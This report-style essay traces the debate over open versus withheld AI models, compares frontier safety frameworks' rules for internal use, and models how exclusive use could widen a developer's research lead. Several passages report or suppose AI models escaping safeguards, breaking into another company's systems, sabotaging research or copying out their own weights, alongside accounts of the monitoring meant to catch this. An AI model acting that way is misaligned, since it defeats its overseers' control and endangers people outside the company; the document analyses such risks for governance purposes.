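GPT-3 followed in 2020. OpenAI never published its weights and instead sold access through an API. Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report before moving to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, placed this choice on her six-level gradient of release. Her examples from before 2023 show how much outsiders' access differs between levels.

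| Level of release | What outsiders could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the developer chose to publish, if anything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use successively larger versions | GPT-2 during 2019 |
| Hosted | Enter requests through an app or website | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect the model to their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the model without getting every component, such as its training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
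| Fully open | Run, modify and inspect all the components | BLOOM |

More open release makes auditing and outside research easier but misuse harder to control. A developer can also restrict access to selected people at several of these levels, though this does not always work. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

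Solaiman found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally fairly open, whereas large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed. Safety could explain part of this pattern, since stronger models may need more safeguards. But large companies were also the main organisations able to build the largest models, and they had commercial reasons to keep them closed.

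She was concerned about concentration in who shapes models as well as in who can use them. Companies with the data and computing power to build these systems also influence how the systems behave and where research goes next. At the most closed end of her gradient, only a select group inside the developer knows that a finished model exists.

### Howard's case against licensing

In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, made the concentration argument in detail in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. The white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models and raised the possibility of requiring a licence to deploy or even develop one.

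Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator that demands this guarantee will therefore have to limit the public to a narrow, controlled service instead of the model itself. Some of the developer's staff will still have the full model. If AI becomes enormously powerful, they will have far more power than everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

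Howard argued that people without full access would then try to get it. He estimated that training a comparable model cost about $100 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford. Others could steal the weights through hacking, bribery or blackmail. Ambitious people would seek senior jobs at the developers or the agencies that regulated them. He thought enforcing limits on training would require surveillance of personal computers, because people could combine the graphics chips in gaming machines to train a model.

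People with the full weights could also extend their lead by building better models faster. They could study and modify the models in ways that customers could not, and researchers were already using models to write training data for new ones. Licensing would add another barrier for newcomers and give immense power to the board that issued the licences. Howard feared a society of "haves" and "have-nots" that might be impossible to reverse without violence.

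He preferred to make powerful models widely available, so that many more people could work on defences, and to regulate how people used them. For instance, a company using AI in medicine might face strict rules, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it.

Howard's claims already contain most of the modern argument about withheld models, but they are in some tension with each other. If many companies can train a frontier model and thieves can easily copy one, restrictions will not leave power with just a few developers. They might leave it with several thousand rich or unscrupulous organisations, which would be alarming for other reasons.

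The barriers have turned out to be higher than he expected. Leading models now cost several times his estimate to develop, and nobody seems to have trained one on a network of gaming computers. Some of his other claims are also out of date:

- He wrote that the best open models were not as good as GPT-4. Newer open-weight models have long since overtaken it, though closed models have improved too.
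- He warned that the European Union's AI Act might effectively ban open-source foundation models. The version that negotiators agreed partly exempted them, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note.
- He argued that there was time to learn before regulating, citing an estimate that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as its users' estimate for the first general AI system, although the two definitions differ.

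Faster progress weakens the case for waiting, but it makes the feedback loop that he described more worrying.

### Sharing without releasing weights

Later in 2023, Elizabeth Seger and 21 co-authors took a different view from Howard, who hoped that wide access would favour defenders. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, they agreed that openness had brought large benefits to most software and AI, but they expected that releasing some future models openly would help attackers more than defenders. An attacker with the weights could remove the safeguards and train the model in dangerous new skills, while defenders would find many of its flaws difficult to understand and fix.

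They also argued that developers could achieve some of the goals of openness by other means. For outside scrutiny, a developer can give access to independent auditors, offer trusted researchers an API that lets them fine-tune the model more freely, or pay members of the public to report failures. OpenAI offered $20,000 worth of prizes for reports of ChatGPT's failures and received more than 1,500 submissions, but these added few discoveries to those of its own testers.

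People can also benefit from a model without using it. For example, a drug-discovery model might be able to design poisons as well as medicines, but a vetted laboratory could use it under strict controls and make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

Some research still needs nearly complete access to the weights, especially interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* treated this as less important because the methods of the time could not handle the largest models. That soon changed, and in May 2024 Anthropic published an interpretability study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Outsiders could not have repeated the study without the weights.

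Openness is harder to replace when the goal is to spread control. Seger and her co-authors distinguished between control over developing AI, using it, profiting from it and governing it. Releasing weights spreads control over development the most and control over governance the least. But the cost of training a successor limits even the effect on development, and the original developer can build outsiders' improvements into its own products.

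They suggested democratically selected boards, public deliberation on important decisions, and government regulation. These measures could constrain a developer that kept its model weights private, but only if a company or government adopted and maintained them, whereas people who have downloaded a model don't need anyone's continuing permission to use it.

Vetted access has a similar weakness. A developer with too many applications might favour researchers who support its commercial interests, or choose a friendly auditor. Researchers who are free to publish whatever they find might still need the developer's permission to run their most important experiment. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* proposed an intermediary to decide who gets access, and suggested the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce as one option. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, which has mainly tested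 models itself.

### The marginal-risk test

Arguments about open models often left out what people could already do without them. Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing marginal risk, which is how much an open model increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. If a search engine already provides clear instructions for a crime, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

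*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the test:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of additional risk from releasing the weights.
5. Work out how difficult it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues considered the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, the search for security flaws in software. The reasoning for an open model in early 2024 might start with the threat that a criminal uses it to find a flaw in a popular program and break into computers that run it. Criminals could already search for flaws with fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Defenders had fuzzers too, and Google ran them continuously on about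 a thousand open-source projects. There was little evidence that open models found many serious flaws that these tools missed. Software companies could also run the models on their own code before releasing it. But this reasoning depends on defenders looking for the flaws and users installing the fixes, which a hospital with old equipment may struggle to do.

The low risk rating from 2024 would not hold for a model that found many more flaws than existing tools, faster than anyone could repair them. Developers had this kind of danger in mind when they began withholding models because of their cyber abilities in 2026. The 2024 rating is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models today, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences developed.

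"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) examined seven kinds of misuse and found that, in most cases, earlier studies had not clearly assessed how much risk open models added beyond existing technology. Researchers disagreed about the risk of misuse partly because they were addressing different parts of the problem. These findings were a good reason to doubt confident claims that open models were dangerous, but they did not show that the models were safe.

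The US government reached a similarly cautious position. An executive order of October 2023 had required the Department of Commerce to report on open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, which also considered marginal risk, in July 2024. The NTIA advised the government not to restrict the open-weight models then available because the evidence did not justify it, but the evidence did not rule out a need for restrictions later. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence about new models, decide which signs of danger would justify intervention, and be ready to restrict access if they appeared.

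### Models in their developers' hands

The debate was mostly about what outsiders should be able to do with a model. Solaiman's gradient would put an unused model at the same level as one doing much of its developer's research, provided outsiders could use neither. The marginal-risk test measures the harm that releasing weights might add, but nobody proposed a matching test for the power a developer might gain by keeping them. Howard came closest with his feedback loop, but his proposals for regulating use focused on risky applications such as medicine and didn't include rules for a developer's own research.

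This was understandable when models could contribute little to that research. Many closed models were also on sale, so people could reasonably take "closed" to mean that customers could use a model but couldn't get its weights. But GPT-4 already showed that a developer could have a much better model than its customers for a while. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. When OpenAI announced the model, it said it had been using GPT-4 internally for programming, sales, customer support and content moderation, and to help people evaluate the output of other AI systems. It didn't say how much of this work it had done in the seven months before release, or how much GPT-4 had helped. Later in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frontier safety frameworks, where they could set rules for such internal use.

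## What company safety frameworks allow inside the company, 2023–2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

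The precautions in these frameworks either protect the weights from theft or limit what people can do with a model. Companies differ on whether the precautions must be in place before they sell the model, before their own staff use it, or before they train it further.

Under its first framework, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reports, but it could keep developing one that it rated "high". Its researchers could therefore have worked on a high-risk model that the framework barred from release.

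### METR's case against waiting for release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, objected to this focus on release. Checking a product just before it goes on sale makes sense when the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger people outside the company while the company is only storing it or using it in-house.

One danger is theft, which becomes possible as soon as the model's weights exist. METR points out that training a model is harder to undo than offering it to the public. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by closing its public service, but someone could still steal the weights.

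Employees might also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR thought society probably wouldn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. The model itself might pursue goals its developer never intended, a problem known as misalignment. A misaligned model working inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade people to help it. Some of this could happen during training, before any test the company schedules for the week before launch.

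METR still considered tests before release necessary, but it wanted companies to run them earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted companies to avoid training models that their safeguards could not handle, monitor internal use, protect whistleblowers, and publish their rules for making these decisions. METR conceded that keeping a model secret provides a little security, since thieves may not know the model exists.

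These dangers were mostly hypothetical in early 2025, but the third has since become much less so. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes other incidents in which models escaped their safeguards during testing. There is less evidence of misuse by staff, but outsiders would also be less likely to hear about it.

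### Tighter and looser rules since 2024

Several companies added rules for internal use in 2025. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before large-scale internal use of some models with dangerous cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind expanded its oversight of internal deployments in September 2025, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

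Other changes gave the companies more freedom. The same OpenAI update allowed the release of "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard its policy required for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The earlier standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision in its public log, but it concerned one of the dangers METR had described four months earlier.

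Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions set conditions under which the company would have to pause development. The new one relies more on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports that estimate the danger from the company's deployed models. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April it clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it, as any company can.

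Thresholds are getting harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

OpenAI's rules are also changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a companion document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. After the Hugging Face incident, it announced that it would revise the framework. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest full version, and OpenAI has added to it through blog posts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce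 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

### What the latest versions require

The table gives Meta's and xAI's policies as they stood in December 2025, when METR compared them.

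| Company and version | Misuse thresholds | Threshold for automated AI research | What happens to internal use | Who may allow exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Risk Reports; pausing is largely at the company's discretion | Anthropic; a trust can request outside review of Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | "High": like giving every researcher a capable assistant. "Critical": recursive self-improvement | High: allowed with security controls; large-scale use of a High cyber model also needs safeguards against misalignment. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has set standards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
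| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can replace any team improving AI at Google | Misuse: allowed without extra deployment safeguards. AI research: high-risk uses need approval | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta (December 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | None | High: core research team only. Critical: development stops if Meta can't reduce the risk | Meta |
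| xAI (December 2025) | Weapons and cyberattacks | None, though the policy covers loss of control | No condition for halting development | xAI |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have fairly similar rules for public release. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to judge the remaining risk acceptable. If the model reaches one of the main thresholds, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk enough.

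Both frameworks allow access for vetted users. OpenAI can argue that a release is safe because the people receiving the model are trustworthy, and can set different limits for different users. Google DeepMind can let a small group of trusted testers use a model before completing the model's formal assessment, if the governance function accepts the risk.

Both also consider what competitors have released. Google DeepMind considers whether a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, since its own release would then add less danger. OpenAI can lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. A company could therefore release a model it had withheld because a competitor used weaker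 safeguards, even though the withheld model was no safer than before. This would shorten the time that one company had such a model to itself.

Google DeepMind distinguishes most clearly between use by outsiders and use by staff. For misuse, it says deployment safeguards are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For AI research, it also requires them before "high-risk internal deployment", such as using the model to automate research or build the company's security systems. It can still train a model further without them, but must protect the weights.

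These weight-protection rules limit the developer a little. Once a model reaches one of Google's misuse thresholds, Google considers further development acceptable only if the model's weights have the recommended level of security or the company decides that another level is adequate. This may be why METR counted an earlier version of Google's framework among eight policies with conditions for halting development. But good security mainly makes the model harder for outsiders, such as rivals and spies, to copy, and a developer that meets the requirement can keep using it.

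### How fast is too fast?

The AI-research thresholds matter most for the argument about concentration because they could limit the use that is supposed to extend a developer's lead, but they are set quite high.

Anthropic's threshold originally referred to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought it might. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress, because they could still have to wait for scarce chips to run their experiments. A company might therefore benefit a good deal from its model before the model reached the threshold.

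OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Such a model would give OpenAI a large advantage over a competitor without one, but the framework's only specific requirement at this level is better security.

At the Critical level, development must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach this level by becoming a superhuman research scientist, or by producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. A company that cut this to five weeks would still be below the speed threshold, at four times the 2024 pace, although its model might already meet the "superhuman" test.

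The speed test also depends on past events, so a model would fail it only after OpenAI had benefited from several months of extremely fast research. Google's first research threshold has the same problem, because it applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development". Its second threshold, the ability to replace a whole research team at a similar cost, doesn't require the company to use the model first.

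The Meta and xAI policies that METR compared had no threshold for automated AI research. Under those policies, either company could have let a model take over much of its research without crossing a threshold, unless the model also posed another danger that the policy covered.

### A model that crosses only a cyber threshold

Suppose a company completes testing of a model and finds that it can attack well-defended computer networks from start to finish. The model is only moderately useful for AI research and shows no sign of being able to evade oversight. Who may use it the next day?

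Google DeepMind can't release the model to the public until its staff have developed and tested safeguards, written a safety case and obtained approval. A few trusted outside testers might get access sooner. Google employees can use the model immediately, because the framework requires no deployment safeguards against misuse by them. The company must protect the weights against theft, including by insiders, which might involve background checks and staff who look for insider threats. Engineers could have the model write code for the next training run, since it hasn't reached the threshold that would require a review of such work.

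OpenAI would probably rate the same model High for cybersecurity. Customers would also have to wait for safeguards, except for any small trusted group OpenAI approved. Employees could use the model once it had the required security, which includes limiting each person's access to what their job needs. Large-scale internal use would also require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI says a model with strong cyber skills might escape its restrictions or disable monitoring, and the company could then lose track of other dangers.

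Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reads the cyber rule the same way, but says only that this is "probably" what OpenAI means. The framework doesn't define "large-scale". The limit presumably falls somewhere between giving the model to fifty security researchers and giving it to every engineer, and much of the advantage from internal use lies in that same range.

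OpenAI's newer rules would make staff wait longer to use a new model. Since November 2026, the company has described a safety review before any internal deployment. It also monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. After the review, staff can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

To reach OpenAI's Critical level, a more powerful model would have to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Under the framework, OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified the necessary safeguards and security standards. The framework doesn't explicitly forbid staff to use the model as it is.

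In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met new, stricter security rules and could continue, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools.

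Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on how one reads it. A model that might be Critical may not yet have "reached" that level, and the new security rules may count as the standards OpenAI had to specify. On a stricter reading, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had revised the framework, because it wrote in 2025 that it expected to make that revision before any model reached Critical. Either way, OpenAI restricted itself much more than Google's published rules would require for a misuse threshold.

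### Why companies trust their own staff

Google DeepMind gives the most direct reason for treating employees differently from the public. It considers the risk of misuse by insiders low enough to manage with its normal controls, such as background checks and access limits. It also says small, private deployments may be much safer than public ones. This is plausible because a company knows who its employees are and can dismiss them, but knows very little about most people who open an account.

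A company's staff is also less likely than a large public user base to include someone who wants to misuse the model. If one person in a million wants to attack a power station, a service with a hundred million users has about a hundred of them, while a company with five thousand employees probably has none. But one dishonest employee may have much better access than any of those users, including to a version of the model without refusals. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, was also a known member of a small, vetted group.

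The companies also have a practical reason to allow internal use before a dangerous model's safeguards are ready, since they have to run the model to build those safeguards. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse requests, so it can measure what a determined attacker might get out of them. It also has its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments.

That is a good argument for letting a small team test the model, but a much weaker one for letting the whole company use it for ordinary work. Meta's framework separated these uses at its High level, where it limited access to a core research team while that team tried to reduce the risk. Google's misuse rules don't make this distinction.

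Companies also monitored their staff's use less closely than it might have seemed. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. The improved system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If it raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

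This might catch an employee who used a model to steal data, but it seems much less likely to catch executives using a model for an authorised project that outsiders would object to.

### Do the frameworks leave developers free?

The argument that withholding a model concentrates power depends on the developer being free to use a model it can't release. Google's misuse thresholds and OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons largely allow this. Under both, a company that finds a model too dangerous for the public must improve security but can still let employees use the model for ordinary work.

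At their highest risk levels, some company frameworks restrict development and internal use. OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development at its Critical level, and Meta promised to "stop development" of a critical-risk model if it could not reduce the risk. Meta's High level would also have prevented most of the company from using the model. OpenAI's rule on large-scale use of cyber models and Google's rule on high-risk internal uses are less strict, and let the company proceed once it meets their conditions.

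It is harder to tell what Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks allow inside the company. Anthropic's current approach leaves a lot to the company's own assessment of risk, so what its staff may do with a particular model depends on decisions the company can make case by case. METR found that xAI's policy sets conditions for stopping deployment but not development, and xAI described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

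Google DeepMind promises to formally assess a model for dangerous capabilities before the model's first external deployment. A model that never leaves the company might therefore never be due for this assessment, although Google DeepMind runs other checks throughout development "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework, by contrast, explicitly covers important agents that only its staff use, if they represent a substantial advance.

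Most of the people who interpret these rules work for the company that benefits. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, or delegates the job, and can make decisions without the group, though the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind doesn't name the body that accepts risks on its behalf, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement. Google does aim to inform governments if a model that has reached one of its main thresholds poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with.

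Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, to examine its models during training and internal use. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

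These evaluators will look for misaligned models and weak safeguards, which most of the internal rules also address. None of the five frameworks limits how far ahead of its competitors a company may get by using a model it won't sell. A developer that secured its weights, monitored its model and satisfied every reviewer could still reserve the model for its own use.

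## How exclusive use in AI research could widen a lead

When a developer keeps its best model for its own research, how much its lead grows depends on how much the model speeds up that research and how soon competitors get equally good models.

### The research feedback loop

Building a frontier model takes extensive programming, experimentation and training data, and an existing model can help with all of it. Engineers can have the model write and debug the code that trains its successor. Researchers can have it set up experiments, monitor them and analyse the results, so they can test more ideas in a week. It can also produce training data by writing practice problems and checking attempts to solve them. The developer then finishes its next model earlier, and that model is better at the same work than the current one.

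This role grew gradually. When Anthropic built the first Claude, its staff wrote code much as people at other technology companies did. From 2023 they copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had coding agents that could write and edit entire files.

Other technologies have also sped up their own development. Faster chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But a new chip can't be used until a factory produces it, whereas a company can use a better training method almost at once. This is why *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on improvements in software. It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

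They also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of words, per day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on each of a set of research tasks lasting up to a working day, so OpenAI's computing power could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate describes a possible future in which models match the best human researchers and cost no more to run than today's. Access to a model is only part of the advantage, since very few customers could afford to run a million copies.

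A chart that OpenAI published in September 2026 shows its median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from roughly $150 in July to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the increase began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, employees had the model about a month before the first customers. Researchers who spend four times as much on AI don't necessarily make four times as much progress.

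### When progress speeds itself up

The main formal account of the feedback loop comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that AI does all AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Progress then comes only from software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find.

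The simplest illustration starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers, and later four. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling needs.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if progress fades | Time | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Time |
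|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Progress accelerates if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has doubled by then.

Eth and Davidson express this with a variable *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. "Cumulative" means all the effort that anyone has ever put into the field. Doubling the software once therefore takes 1/*r* doublings of that effort. Since the AI workforce doubles along with the software, each doubling takes 2ᵏ times as long as the one before, where

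*k* = 1/*r* − 1.

When *r* is exactly 1, *k* is zero and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last, and if *r* is 3, each takes about 37% less time. (This ignores the fact that researchers working in parallel tend to duplicate one another's work.)

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With *r* at 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even as it slows. *r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because a fixed set of chips must have some physical limit to what it can do.

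The value of *r* also affects the gap between the leader in the table and a rival that follows the same path, always three months behind. In the accelerating case, the leader has completed three doublings after five months and the rival one, so the leader's software is four times as efficient. After seven months, the leader has completed seven doublings and the rival two, so the leader's software is 32 times as efficient. If progress fades instead, both have completed four doublings by month 20. Patel's prediction that the same lag will cover a larger difference in capability therefore holds in the accelerating case but not in the fading one.

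### Estimates of *r*

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, which measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field.

Davidson and Houlden later adjusted such figures in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) to account for shortages of computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research.

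| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | 0.8 | |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency (Epoch AI) | 1.6 | |
| Linear programming (Epoch AI) | 1.1 | |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (Epoch AI) | 3.5 | |
| Eth and Davidson's overall guess | | About 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
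| Ho and Whitfill, three areas | 1.2–1.9 | 0.7–2.1; 0.4–2.7; 1.1–3.2 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Only one of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals lies entirely above 1. The fields also differ in relevance, since linear programming and satisfiability solvers are mathematical tools that don't usually rely on the neural networks behind modern AI.

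The estimates may be too high, mainly because computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have needed the extra chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. Counting published authors is also a rough measure of effort, particularly now that many AI researchers work for companies that publish little.

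Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it down. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation produces more cautious estimates, with about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They assume that the developer uses the automated researchers internally and never pauses to understand what these researchers have built or check that it is safe. The results also depend heavily on a guess about how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

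### How strong the loop is now

No company has fully automated its research, but AI self-improvement might become self-sustaining before any does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for this at the point where a small improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. Crossing it doesn't require any particular level of intelligence.

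The best attempt to measure how close AI companies are comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips if the result is above 1:

- **Return to research.** This is essentially *r*. They put it at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources going into research have both been roughly tripling every year.
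- **Extra research from a better model.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI. They had almost no direct evidence for it.
- **Better models from better algorithms.** Models gain about 6.5 ECI points each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1, each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

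Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase.

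The fourfold figure is probably too high because it relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, so the true value may be well below 9%. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added much more than the earlier ones. The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If companies' research resources are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research may have fallen below 1, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

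In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They think any acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, but they don't find the evidence for any of those reasons overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### An invented example with two developers

A developer can widen its lead without a self-sustaining loop if it speeds up its research more than its rivals speed up theirs. In an invented example, developers A and B start level, and each would gain 15 capability points a year without help from AI.

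A has a withheld model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast. B uses a public model that makes its research 1.2 times as fast. After a year, A has gained 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 points and B has gained 15 × 1.2 = 18. The table shows the results for other speedups.

| A's model | B's model | A's gain | B's gain | A's lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld, 1.5 times | Public, 1.2 times | 22.5 | 18 | 4.5 points |
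| Withheld, 2.0 times | Public, 1.2 times | 30 | 18 | 12 points |
| Withheld, 2.0 times | B's own withheld model, 1.8 times | 30 | 27 | 3 points |
| Withheld, 2.0 times | B's own withheld model, 2.0 times | 30 | 30 | None |

B gains 18 points a year, so a lead of 4.5 points equals three months of its progress and a lead of 12 points equals eight months. The lead would grow faster if A's better models kept raising its research speed. If A's speed rose from 1.5 times in the first year to 2.0 times in the second while B's stayed at 1.2, A would be 16.5 points ahead after two years.

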